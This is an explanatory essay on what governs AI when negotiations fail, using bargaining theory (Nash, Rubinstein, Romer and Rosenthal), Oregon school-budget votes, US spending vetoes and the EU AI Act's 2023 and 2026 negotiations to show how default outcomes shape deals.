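# What Governs AI When Treaties, Laws and Industry Agreements Fail

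## What a default outcome is

A default outcome is the rule or situation that holds if the parties to a negotiation reach no agreement. Talks about artificial intelligence end in one quite often. On 28 April 2026, for instance, negotiators for the European Parliament, the EU's national governments and the European Commission met to negotiate a delay to part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. That part imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as health, creditworthiness and law enforcement, and companies had to meet them from 2 August. Foo (2026) reported in *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* that the talks ended after 12 hours without a deal. All three institutions wanted a delay and supported the same new dates, but the Act was already law, so the 2 August date still stood, as Casovan pointed out in *AI Act Omnibus*.

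Bargaining theorists also call the default the reversion point. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied local votes on public spending and called it the "status quo" or "fall-back position", meaning whatever prevails if voters reject a proposal. Their examples were a budget of zero and last year's budget. A voter who thinks a proposed school budget is too high will probably still vote for it if rejecting it would close the schools, but against it if rejecting it would restore last year's budget.

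"Status quo" can be a misleading name for a default outcome, because it ordinarily means the way things are now, and a default can either preserve that or change it considerably. On 28 April, no company had to follow the high-risk rules, but by default companies would have to follow them about three months later, without another vote.

Whether the parties escape the default depends on the veto players, the actors whose consent is needed to change it. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced the term in 1995 in *Decision Making in Political Systems*. Some veto players get their position from a constitution, such as a president who must sign bills. Others get it through politics. *Veto Players*, a later discussion of Tsebelis's theory, gives the example of a party that joins a governing coalition and can typically block policy changes from then on.

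The bargaining range is the set of deals that every necessary party prefers to the default. Suppose the law gives AI companies 30 days to report a serious accident. Both chambers of a legislature want a shorter deadline, but one would rather keep 30 days than go below ten. The bargaining range is then ten to 30 days. Now suppose the default is no reporting requirement at all, which both chambers think is worse. The reluctant chamber might accept a five-day deadline, even though neither chamber has changed its opinion about deadlines.

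If the range is empty, even skilled negotiators cannot reach a deal. But talks can also fail when a deal is possible, so a breakdown is poor evidence that the range was empty. European negotiators failed to agree on 28 April but reached a provisional agreement nine days later, as Vaid Dhulia (2026) reported in *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules*.

The number of veto players varies with the procedure. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, and the elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must both adopt the same text. They usually agree on that text in trilogues, closed negotiations between the three institutions. A US federal law needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and then the president's signature, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills also need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end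 debate. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and some of the forums where states draft treaties work by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. Adding a veto player can shrink the bargaining range but cannot widen it, which is one reason to expect defaults to last longest where everyone has a veto.

### Five forms of default

In AI governance the default takes one of these forms, or a mixture of them:

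1. General law continues unchanged. If a faulty AI device injures a patient, the patient can sue the maker under ordinary product liability rules, whether or not there is a statute on AI.
2. A scheduled rule takes effect, meaning a rule that lawmakers have already enacted with a set start date. The EU's high-risk duties were in this position in April 2026.
3. An existing limit expires. AI has few limits old enough to run out, so the plainest example is nuclear: New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian long-range arsenals, lapsed in February 2026.
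4. Another rule-maker fills the gap. The US Congress has passed no general statute on AI, and state legislatures have written laws of their own.
5. Each company or country follows its own policy. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge from the 2024 summit in Seoul, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and each company picks its own.

Some default outcomes are much easier to predict than others. Anyone can look up a general law, a start date or an expiry date in advance, and it takes effect without a further decision. It is harder to predict what a state legislature will pass next year or how a company will rewrite its safety policy, because people have yet to make those choices. A negotiator weighing a poor deal against no deal has to guess at them, and two negotiators may guess differently. The forms also overlap, since each country's own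 policy usually takes over when a limit expires.

When an old law stays in force, its effect may still change. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) starts from the observation that policies made for today's world will fit tomorrow's only imperfectly, because technology and society keep changing. Others call this kind of change, in which a law's effect shifts while its text stays the same, policy drift. Because AI changes quickly, a legislature that does nothing for three years may end up with a rather different policy from the one it started with.

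### Why "no rules" is rarely the default

When AI negotiations fail, existing law usually still applies. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) lists laws that bind AI companies because they bind companies in general, including those on negligence, consumer protection, antitrust, intellectual property and deceptive practices. International humanitarian law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapon they use, so states that fail to agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons still have that duty.

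In the United States the main fallback is tort law, under which an injured person can sue for damages. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the country's current default for governing the most advanced AI systems. One branch, product liability, covers products with a manufacturing defect, a defective design or inadequate warnings, and courts often apply it without asking whether the maker was careless. One advantage of tort law over regulation is that it can cover risks nobody has yet identified, because no official has to write a rule about them beforehand (*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, 2025).

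The new European rules, too, were added to older ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act that summer, notes in its preamble that conduct covered by the Act's new ban on nonconsensual AI-made sexual images of real people may also break criminal law, and that the ban does not prevent prosecution under that law. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the Act applies together with the EU's existing safety legislation, which would still be in force if the Act had never passed.

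This general law has had its clearest success so far in copyright, where the AI company Anthropic agreed in 2025 to the largest known settlement. Outside copyright, *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* finds that cases under consumer protection and accountability law remain isolated, come from a few jurisdictions and have done little to shape precedent worldwide. Even a statute that seems suited to AI may not be enough. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 spreads responsibility for a harmful product along the whole supply chain, which in AI can include one firm that trains a model, another that adapts it and a third that sells it to the public. But the Act assigns liability to a "manufacturer", "seller" or "service provider", and according to the *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) it is unclear whether those words cover everyone in the AI chain.

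Liability also mostly takes effect after the harm, when a court awards damages to someone who can prove where the harm came from. That works tolerably for a defective toy, much less well for a cyberattack that a stranger carried out with a chatbot's help, and not at all for a harm so large that it bankrupts the company responsible. Ball similarly thinks existing law is reasonably well suited to self-driving cars and drones, but not to the development of frontier models.

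Ball's own proposal shows how a default of this sort affects bargaining. Developers could volunteer for oversight by private certifying bodies that the government has authorised, and in return the law would shield them from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models. The offer appeals to a developer only to the extent that it fears those suits, so a company that expects to win them all, or never to face one, has nothing to gain from signing up.

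### Failure, thin deals and postponement

News reports tend to use "failure" for any disappointing end to a negotiation, but three different results can hide under the word.

When negotiations fail outright, the parties adopt no text and the default applies, even if they agree to meet again. The European negotiators planned another round within about two weeks, but in the meantime the high-risk rules were still due to apply on 2 August.

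A thin deal is an agreement with little content, which the parties accept because the default is worse for them, though not necessarily for the public. For example, a government that has invited the world's press to a summit may simply want to avoid everyone leaving with nothing to sign. One way to recognise a thin deal is to check whether it requires signatories to do anything they were previously free not to do. If it doesn't, the old default still governs their conduct, and the signatures mainly make that harder to notice.

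A postponement is a real agreement that changes a date and needs all the votes a law requires. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in its AI Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The old date remained the law even after lawmakers reached a provisional deal on 7 May, because Parliament and Council still had to adopt the text formally. As late as 30 June, Angene (2026), in *The Digital AI Omnibus*, told a law firm's clients that the original Act would apply as written if the amendment was not adopted in time. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old date, according to another law firm, Steptoe.

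Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies need for compliance were late, as were the national bodies meant to check it. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time. That is a little harsh, because the amendment did more than change dates. It also added the ban on sexual images and took machinery out of the Act's direct reach. But Raposo's description seems about right for most high-risk systems, since the main duties remain and companies will meet them later.

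The new dates set by a delay are themselves a scheduled rule. If nobody legislates again, the duties start in December 2027, and anyone who wants a further delay will have to win the votes for it. Dziuda and Loeper model negotiations in which each agreement becomes the default for the next one. A thin deal can work the same way if later negotiators treat its text as their starting point.

### Nested defaults

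A default often has its own default. If countries fail to agree on an AI treaty, national law governs, or EU law in Europe. If a national legislature also fails to pass an AI law, state or provincial law may apply. If the state or province has no AI law either, general law and the company's own policy govern.

The lowest level of this arrangement is local. In the United States tort law belongs to the states, and in the European Union each member state sets its own, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). If a chatbot harms two people in the same way, their claims may therefore differ between Texas and Oregon, or between Portugal and Poland. When the higher levels fail, the default for a global company is a set of laws that vary from place to place.

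The lower layers can apply even while the higher ones are working. Tort law applies the whole time, and American states can legislate without waiting for Congress to fail to act. When a higher layer is missing, more depends on the lower ones.

Nesting matters for bargaining because parties to the same negotiation can face different defaults. If treaty talks collapse, an EU member state still has the AI Act, while a government with no AI statute is left with general law and whatever its companies choose to do. The two may therefore want a treaty for different reasons and with different urgency. To estimate how bad failure would be, each has to forecast what lawmakers at lower levels will do.

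An agreement at a higher level can also remove rules at a lower one. In the United States, federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. If Congress barred the states from regulating AI without setting a standard of its own, state AI statutes would no longer apply, and developers would answer to general law and their own policies. The ban might also block some state tort claims, depending on its wording.

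## Bargaining models of the default

Economists and political scientists model the default in two settings. In one, the parties bargain over how to divide a gain, and each party's share depends on what it would have without a deal. In the other, one actor makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and the others compare it with the rule that would apply if they refused.

### Dividing a gain

The standard model of bargaining comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which describes two rational people who could benefit from cooperating in more than one way and who know each other's preferences completely. Every possible agreement gives each person some utility, a number that measures how much that person wants the result. Having no agreement also gives each person some utility, and bargaining theorists call that pair of numbers the disagreement point.

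Nash then asked which agreement the two should expect to reach, and laid down conditions for the answer. No other available agreement may be better for both of them. If their positions are mirror images, they must do equally well. Removing agreements that they would not have chosen anyway must not change the one they choose, and neither may a change in the scale on which we measure one person's utility. Only one rule meets all these conditions. If an agreement gives the parties u₁ and u₂, and no agreement gives them d₁ and d₂, they pick the agreement that maximises

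(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

which is the product of their gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose two parties are splitting 10 units of money and both would get nothing without a deal. If the first takes x, the product of their gains is x × (10 − x), which is largest when x is 5, so they get 5 each. Now suppose the first party would have 4 without a deal. The product becomes (x − 4) × (10 − x), which is largest when x is 7, so the split is 7 and 3. The deal adds 6 to what the parties would have anyway, and they share that 6 equally.

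When the parties are dividing money, each gets its own default plus half of whatever the deal adds. Raising a party's default by one unit increases its share by half a unit, and so does lowering the other side's default by one unit. A party can therefore gain from a default that hurts it, as long as the default hurts the other side more. If the parties are dividing 10, and failure would cost the first party 2 and the second party 6, the deal is worth 18 more than failure, so the first party gets 7 and the second gets 3.

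Without money, the gains need not look equal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a few possessions. The best trade gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife in return for a book, a whip, a ball and a bat. By their own valuations, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other trade gives a higher product of gains than this one's 60. Bill's larger number doesn't mean he did better than Jack, because the model gives no way to compare a unit of Bill's utility with a unit of Jack's.

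Nash's bargaining solution depends a good deal on the disagreement point. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, replaced the condition that no other agreement may be better for both people with the requirement only that the deal leave each person better off than the status quo. He arrived at the same solution.

### Leaving the talks and waiting them out

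Nash did not model the haggling. Ariel Rubinstein did in 1982, with two parties who take turns making offers and lose a little with every round of delay. Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that this is a separate justification for the equal split. Suppose the parties are dividing 10, and each round of delay makes any given sum worth 1% less to both. If the party making the offer keeps v, it must give the other 0.99v, which is just enough to stop the other from refusing and making the next offer. The two shares add up to 10, so v is about 5.03. The small advantage of going first disappears as the rounds get shorter.

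The more patient side in a negotiation tends to get a better deal. In Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), Aruna will sell a house for £50,000 or more and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. If they are equally impatient, they will probably settle on £60,000. If Aruna is in no hurry and Mohan is desperate, the price might be £69,000. Muthoo thinks this is one reason why rich countries tend to get better terms than poor ones in trade talks.

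An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the talks for good. *Outside Options* (Muthoo, 2009) gives the example of an academic negotiating a salary with one university while holding a fixed offer from another. Suppose one of the two parties splitting 10 could leave and collect 4 elsewhere. If the two are equally patient, the split stays at 5 and 5, rather than the 7 and 3 that Nash's formula would suggest, because the party already expects 5 by staying and so would not leave for 4. If the offer elsewhere is 6, the party would leave for it unless the other side matched it. The other side has no reason to offer more than that, so the split is 6 and 4.

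An inside option works differently because a party receives it while the talks continue. In Muthoo's *Inside Options* (2009), the seller of a house benefits from the house until it is sold. Suppose one party's income during the talks would be worth 4 in total if the talks never ended. That party then loses less from each round of delay than the other side does, and when the rounds are short the split moves to 7 and 3 in its favour.

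So a fallback worth 4 can have no effect on the split or can shift it by 2, depending on when the party receives it. A law already in force usually resembles an inside option, because anyone who likes it, such as an AI company content with the existing rules, keeps benefiting while legislators disagree. The chance to take the matter to a different forum is an outside option, which matters only if it is better than what the party would get by staying.

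Talks may also collapse for reasons neither party controls. Muthoo supposes that house prices might suddenly rise, after which Aruna would make £3,000 by selling to someone else and Mohan would gain £7,000 by buying elsewhere. These gains total £10,000, which leaves half of the original £20,000 to bargain over. Any price between £53,000 and £63,000 is better for both than waiting for the rise, and an equal split of the remaining £10,000 gives a price of £58,000. Here each party's fallback does affect the price, even though neither would choose to walk away, because there is always some risk that the talks will collapse.

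### The agenda setter

In many institutions one party, such as a committee, an executive or a school board, writes a proposal, and the others can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal called the actor with this power the agenda setter. In their model each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. The setter knows what the voters want and prefers as much spending as possible.

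The same logic applies to the strictness of rules. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest rules), and the pivotal voter, whose vote decides whether a proposal passes, prefers 5. This voter dislikes a rule that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount, and accepts any proposal at least as close to 5 as the default is. If the default is 1, the voter accepts anything from 1 to 9, so a setter who wants 10 proposes 9 and it passes. If the default is 4, the voter accepts nothing above 6, so the same setter can get only 6.

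| Default | Proposals the voter accepts | Result if the setter wants 10 | Result if the setter wants 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 9 | 1 (no change) |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 (no change) |
| 5 | only 5 | 5 (no change) | 5 (no change) |
| 6 | 4 to 6 | 6 (no change) | 4 |
| 8 | 2 to 8 | 8 (no change) | 2 |

A setter who wants 10 does better with a default of 1 than with a default of 4, although 4 is closer to what that setter wants. Under Romer and Rosenthal's Proposition 2, when the default is below the median voter's ideal level, a lower default leads to approved spending that is at least as high, and usually higher. The median voter has as many voters on one side as on the other, and so is pivotal under majority rule. When the default is above the median voter's ideal level, a higher default can help a setter who wants less spending. A setter who wants 2 or less gets 2 if the default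 is 8, but can get no lower than 4 if it is 6.

If the default lies between the voter's and the setter's preferred points, neither can move it. With a default of 8 and a setter at 10, the voter, who wants a lower number, will reject any increase, and the setter can decline to propose a decrease.

If the setter wants more than the voter will accept, the setter proposes the voter's limit and takes the whole gain. With a default of 1, a voter whose ideal is 5 gets 9, which is exactly as bad for the voter as the default. A setter who wants only 7 takes less of the gain, proposing 7 because anything higher would be worse for both. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates the model with a default of 0 and shows that the voter, there an executive with a veto, gains from any policy up to twice the executive's ideal level. It then considers that the executive may be unable to judge which proposals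 would work, a complication that Romer and Rosenthal left out.

Romer and Rosenthal's example was a highway department that wants to replace a bridge and must demolish the old one to do it. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. But in a cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one, as long as the project is worth doing at all.

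Romer and Rosenthal also considered legislation then before Congress that would have reviewed federal programmes from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to eliminate waste, but Romer and Rosenthal thought it might increase it in programmes that most legislators wanted to keep, because an agency that controls the proposal can ask for more when the alternative is no funding. By the same reasoning, voters may be better off if a school board can levy some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with closed schools.

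### Several veto players

The line can also have two veto players, one at 3 and the other at 6. If the default is 1, the player at 3 accepts nothing above 5, while the player at 6 would accept anything up to 10. A setter who wants 10 therefore gets 5, because the player whose ideal is closer to the default sets the limit.

If the default is 4, nothing can replace it, because any stricter rule is worse for the player at 3 and any laxer rule is worse for the player at 6. The same is true of every default from 3 to 6, a range political scientists call the gridlock interval. Its width depends on how far apart the outermost veto players are, not on how many there are. Adding a veto player at 4 leaves the interval unchanged, but adding one at 9 extends it to 9. An actor with the sole power to make proposals also counts, since the default can't change unless that actor wants it to. If only someone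 at 10 can propose, the interval runs from 3 to 10.

A default can therefore survive even though no one likes it much. A rule at 4 may be nobody's ideal, and both players might sincerely tell the public that it needs reform. If changes in technology push the effect of an old rule outside the interval, reform becomes possible without anyone changing their views.

### School budgets in Oregon

The best evidence for the agenda-setter model comes from school budgets in Oregon. Each school district could spend a certain amount without a vote and needed a majority of local voters to spend more. That default amount was based on the district's tax base in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Superintendents in the 1970s therefore could not change the default, which in many districts was zero or too low to keep the schools open.

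Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed budget votes in 111 of these districts for the 1971–72 school year, when the average first proposal was $957 per student. They estimated that a default below about $211 per student was too low to run the schools. Districts with a default just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it. The underlying estimate was nearly three times its standard error, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, though the sample is small.

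They also found that voters behaved as if state aid to schools did not exist. The aid averaged $229 per student, and if voters had known about it, they would have considered nearly every district above the threshold. The schools thus benefited from voters' mistaken belief about the default. Negotiators respond to the default they believe applies, which may differ from the one set by law.

Voters rejected the first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts, and the law let a district try again several times. Sixteen superintendents put the same proposal to the voters again and three asked for slightly more, although one would expect smaller budgets if they were learning from defeat. Most won on the second or third attempt. Ladha and colleagues suggest that turnout rose among parents as closure came nearer, and that some people who had voted No changed their minds. Voters may have feared the default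 more as its date approached.

Local voters in Oregon shut schools nine times between 1976 and 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. In May 1987 the state's voters amended its constitution to prevent such closures. Under the "safety net", a district whose voters rejected its budget could keep spending the amount they had previously approved.

This was close to an ideal test, since the amendment changed the default while the same boards made the proposals and the same public voted on them. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compares budgets before the change with those from 1987 to 1990. The default had often been zero or very low, and the amendment raised it to at least the previous year's spending in dollars. The paper finds that this sharply limited the boards' ability to use the default as a threat to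 win approval for relatively large budgets, as the agenda-setter model implies.

In the first year, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 65,000 students, fell back on the safety net, and critics renamed it the "safety noose". Voters in Hillsboro rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and all school sports, including a championship football team. These cuts were painful, but much less so than having no school at all, so it was easier to vote No. Because the default was fixed in dollars, it also bought a little less every year as costs rose.

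The amendment applied to the whole state at once, so other changes in Oregon during those years could account for part of the result. The comparison also ends early, because in 1990 voters capped property taxes and required the state to replace the money that schools lost (Gursky 1992, *Property-Tax Limit Forces Cuts in Oregon*). Still, the before-and-after result agrees with the earlier comparison between districts, which used a quite different source of variation.

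The model fits some school boards better than others. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon referenda from 1981 to 1986, finds that large districts used low defaults and implicit threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State and found a similar divide: large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted. Superintendents in small towns may be more restrained because they meet their voters in daily life.

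### Presidents and spending bills

Agenda control also exists at the national level. Congress writes spending bills, and the US president can only sign or veto them. Kiewiet and McCubbins argued in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions* that the veto helps a president who wants to spend less than Congress does, but not one who wants to spend more. Suppose an agency got $100 million last year and will get the same again without a new bill, and Congress wants to give it $120 million. A president who wants $140 million has no leverage, since a veto would cut the figure to $100 million. A president who wants $105 million does have leverage, because $100 million is closer to that than $120 million is. That president would accept up to $110 million, so Congress may have to come down to that amount.

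The possibility of an override limits even this power. Suppose the president wants only $102 million and would accept up to $104 million, but the member whose vote decides an override wants $108 million and would accept up to $116 million. Congress can then pass $116 million and override a veto. The veto threat costs the agency $4 million, instead of the $16 million it would cost if Congress could not override.

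Kiewiet and McCubbins tested this with 1,230 observations from 43 federal agencies over fiscal years 1948 to 1979, comparing what the president requested for each agency with what Congress finally gave it. When the president wanted less than Congress did, a 1% change in the request was associated with a change of about 1% in the final amount. When the president wanted more, the associated change was about 0.46%. The number of Democrats in Congress and the approach of an election also affected budgets, but only when the president lacked leverage. Presidents vetoed 18 spending bills in that period, none for spending too little.

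On the strict version of the argument, the veto gives no influence to a president who wants more spending. Kiewiet and McCubbins would not expect a coefficient of zero, though, since presidents can also appeal to the public or offer legislators favours.

The direction of the asymmetry depends on the default. If Congress failed to renew farm price supports, they would revert to the much higher levels set by a 1938 act. With that default, the veto helps only a president who wants to spend more.

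If the fiscal year began without a new bill, the agencies' funding legally dropped to zero. In practice, Congress passed a temporary measure, usually at the previous year's level or the lowest figure in a pending bill. Kiewiet and McCubbins explain this partly by the fact that few would have believed a threat of zero funding from the House committee that wrote the bills, since its members didn't want to shut down the government. When nobody would let the legal default take effect, the parties bargain from whatever they expect to replace it.

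In *Veto Power and Legislation*, McCarty and Poole (1995) looked beyond spending bills. They used recorded votes from 1961 to 1986 to place presidents, legislators, bills and existing policies on one line from liberal to conservative. In the simple model, a legislator who is closer to the president than the existing policy is can ignore the veto and propose their ideal policy. A legislator who is further away has to accommodate the president, and the resulting bill should be as far from the president as the existing policy, however far away the legislator is.

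The results support the outline of the theory but contradict some of its details. The distance between the president and the existing policy had a weight of 1.23 in the cases of accommodation and 0.30 in the rest, whereas the model implies weights of 1 and 0. The legislator's own position also mattered in both groups, contrary to the model. McCarty and Poole classified 156 of 5,090 successful proposals as accommodation, far fewer than the 778 the simple model implied. They suspect that presidents influence what Congress proposes, or that Congress doesn't know exactly what a president will veto. They studied only proposals that won, so the data exclude bills that were never introduced because they could not have replaced the default.

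### Why talks fail when a deal exists

In all of these models with full information, the parties reach a deal immediately whenever a mutually acceptable one exists. Real negotiators often delay or fail to agree. One reason is private information, meaning that one side knows something about its own preferences or circumstances that the other does not.

In the earlier example, the line runs from 0 to 10, the default is 1 and the setter wants 10. Now the setter doesn't know whether the voter is at 5, which has a probability of 60%, or at 3. A proposal of 5 would pass either way, but a proposal of 9 would pass only if the voter is at 5. If the setter values each step equally, proposing 9 has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.8, compared with a certain 5. So the setter proposes 9. If the voter is at 3, the proposal fails and the default stands, even though both sides would have preferred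 a rule at 4.

The setter has little reason to believe a voter who claims to be at 3, because a voter at 5 would say the same to get a milder proposal. Muthoo argues that a party proves such a claim through costly delay. A company that can't afford a pay rise, for example, will sit out a strike that a profitable company would end by raising pay. In a related model by McCarty and Poole, a new president gains by vetoing early bills, because the vetoes make the president seem more attached to the existing policy. Congress expects this, so it concedes more early in a presidential term than later.

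Commitments can also prevent a deal. A government can strengthen its position in trade talks by stirring up public opinion at home beforehand, so that giving in would hurt it politically. Suppose the gain to be divided is 10. If one government promises its voters 7, the other may well accept 3, which is better than nothing. If both have promised 7, any deal that gives one of them 7 leaves the other with 3. A government that would lose more than 3 by breaking its promise prefers no deal. Rasmusen's model has a milder version of this problem. Each party chooses how tough to be, and being tougher wins a larger share but always increases the risk of a breakdown. Parties equally averse to risk still split the gain equally, and otherwise the more risk-averse party gets less.

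Talks can also fail for the opposite reason, because a party cannot bind itself. A president might accept spending that Congress wants on one programme in return for more money for another. Once the president has signed, little forces Congress to deliver its half, and Kiewiet and McCubbins expect such trades to be hard to enforce. The worry is greater when a deal becomes the default for the next round of talks, because a party that makes a small concession now may be in a weaker position in every later round.

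*How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) shows that whether parties who meet repeatedly learn to restrain themselves depends on what they meet about. If the same proposal comes up forever and a party does better by vetoing it, that party can secure its preferred result in every round whatever the others do, so they have no way to punish it. Restraint becomes possible when the agenda changes. Suppose proposals alternate between one where the first party loses 2 and the second gains 5, and one where the payoffs are reversed. Each party now has a reason to let the proposal that hurts it pass, since a veto might end the other's restraint when the next proposal comes up. This works only if the parties care enough about the future and the agenda spreads the losses between them.

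### Several issues and several rounds

All the examples that place policies on a line assume that the parties disagree about one issue. With more than one issue, they can sometimes replace a default that would survive if they decided each issue separately. Two veto players who would each reject half of a package may both accept the whole if each gains more on one half than it loses on the other. Because they accept both halves in a single vote, neither has to trust the other to make its concession later.

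More issues can also help the agenda setter. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, model a legislature in which one setter makes a series of proposals over a fixed number of rounds. The winner of each vote becomes the default for the next round, and only the final policy takes effect. The voters anticipate this and vote with the final result in mind. The setter cannot commit to future proposals. Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite policy whatever the initial default was, provided that for every policy except that favourite there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when a policy has three or more dimensions. It also holds when the parties can attach transfers of money to any policy, in which case three rounds are enough under majority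 rule.

Dividing money shows how this happens. Suppose three voters have 3 units each by default, and the setter, who has none, wants all 9. With one round left, the setter can offer the first and second voters slightly more than 3 each, take everything from the third, and keep nearly 3. Another round would let the setter win over the third voter with a tiny sum and the first with slightly more than 3, leaving the second with nothing and the setter with nearly 6. One more round would let the setter win over the second and third voters with tiny sums and keep nearly everything.

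A majority votes Yes at the start even if the voters can see this coming. Refusing in the first of three rounds leaves two more, which is enough for the setter to reach the result in which the second voter has nothing and the third has a tiny sum. Those two would each get slightly more if the process ran its full course, so they vote Yes, and they are a majority. Each acts sensibly given what the others will do, but together they lose the 6 units they had between them.

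This result depends on demanding conditions. One actor must control the proposals throughout, and there must be a deadline. If most negotiations met these conditions, the initial default would hardly matter. Ali and colleagues note that in related models where talks can go on indefinitely, the setter's power is severely limited because decisions can always be reopened. A setter without a natural deadline therefore has a reason to create one.

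The result with transfers also requires a voting rule that gives no individual a veto. If the first voter in the example could block any change, the setter could never push that voter below 3, however many rounds there were. The default therefore protects a party with a veto much more than one that a majority can outvote.

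## Scheduled rules in the EU AI Act

The EU has negotiated its AI Act twice, and failure would have had opposite effects. If the December 2023 talks had failed, there would have been no AI Act, which would mainly have hurt people who wanted rules for AI. By spring 2026 the Act was law, and failure would have meant that its strictest duties began on 2 August, which would mainly have hurt companies that wanted more time to comply.

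### December 2023: no deal, no Act

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 to regulate uses of AI according to their risk. Parliament and the Council then added a chapter on general-purpose models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. These are large models, such as OpenAI's GPTs or Google's Gemini, on which other firms build products. In 2023, when most people called them foundation models, the dispute over them nearly stopped the law from passing.

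In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They preferred codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France and Germany each had a young company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that they hoped would compete with American companies. At least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. These three represented almost half, so they needed only one ally. Parliament's negotiators would not accept a law that left out the most powerful systems.

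Parliament also faced a deadline, because Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June 2024 and any text not ready by early spring would pass to its members. They could have taken up the file again, so missing the deadline would have meant no Act for a year or more, and then perhaps a different one. In the meantime, data protection law, product safety law and any statutes national governments passed would have governed AI.

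The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It gave every provider of a general-purpose model duties on documentation and copyright, and also required providers of the most capable models to test for serious risks and report serious incidents. France, Germany and Italy got the industry codes they wanted, but as a way to meet legal duties rather than a substitute for them. Parliament conceded more on live facial recognition in public places. It had voted in June for a complete ban, but accepted a list of exceptions for the police.

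Nash's model would predict something like this, because the party with the most to lose from having no law should make concessions to get one. The outcome is weak evidence for the model, though, because governments also had reasons to fear failure. Few companies would have been well served by 27 different national laws, and the governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

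The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and a year later for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

### 2026: no deal, strict rules in August

The campaign for a delay became a formal proposal on 19 November 2025, when the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would start only after the Commission had decided that companies had enough help to comply, such as technical standards and guidelines. They would start six months after that decision for stand-alone systems and 12 months after it for AI in products. If the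 Commission never made the decision, the duties would start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

This would have let the Commission control the default within those limits. It would also have left companies unsure of their deadlines, which they might have learned only six months ahead.

Parliament and the Council settled their negotiating mandates in March 2026, Parliament on the 26th. Both dropped the condition and made the Commission's latest possible dates fixed. According to Mondaq, the main obstacle in the talks was Annex I, the Act's list of EU product safety laws.

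AI in a product listed in Section A of Annex I has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as the product's own safety law. For a product in Section B, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into the product's own law later. Parliament wanted to move all 12 product groups in Section A, including toys, lifts and medical devices, to Section B. It also drafted amendments to each product law so that the Act's requirements would count as safety requirements there, and it barred the Commission from going further than the Act. The Council wanted to leave the list alone and have the Commission publish guidelines on following both sets of rules at once.

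When the talks collapsed on 28 April over this question, the rules for AI in products were still 15 months away. Everyone agreed on the urgent rules, those for stand-alone systems, but both sets were in the same bill. The institutions could have passed the delay by itself, but that would have removed the pressure to settle the rest, so an institution that wanted something else from the bill had reason to keep it whole.

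The negotiators met again and reached a provisional deal early on Thursday 7 May, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Only machinery moved to Section B. For the other product groups, they added a mechanism that was in neither mandate, which lets the Commission switch off specific requirements of the Act where a product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. They also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so a feature that only assists the user or improves performance will not normally make a product high-risk.

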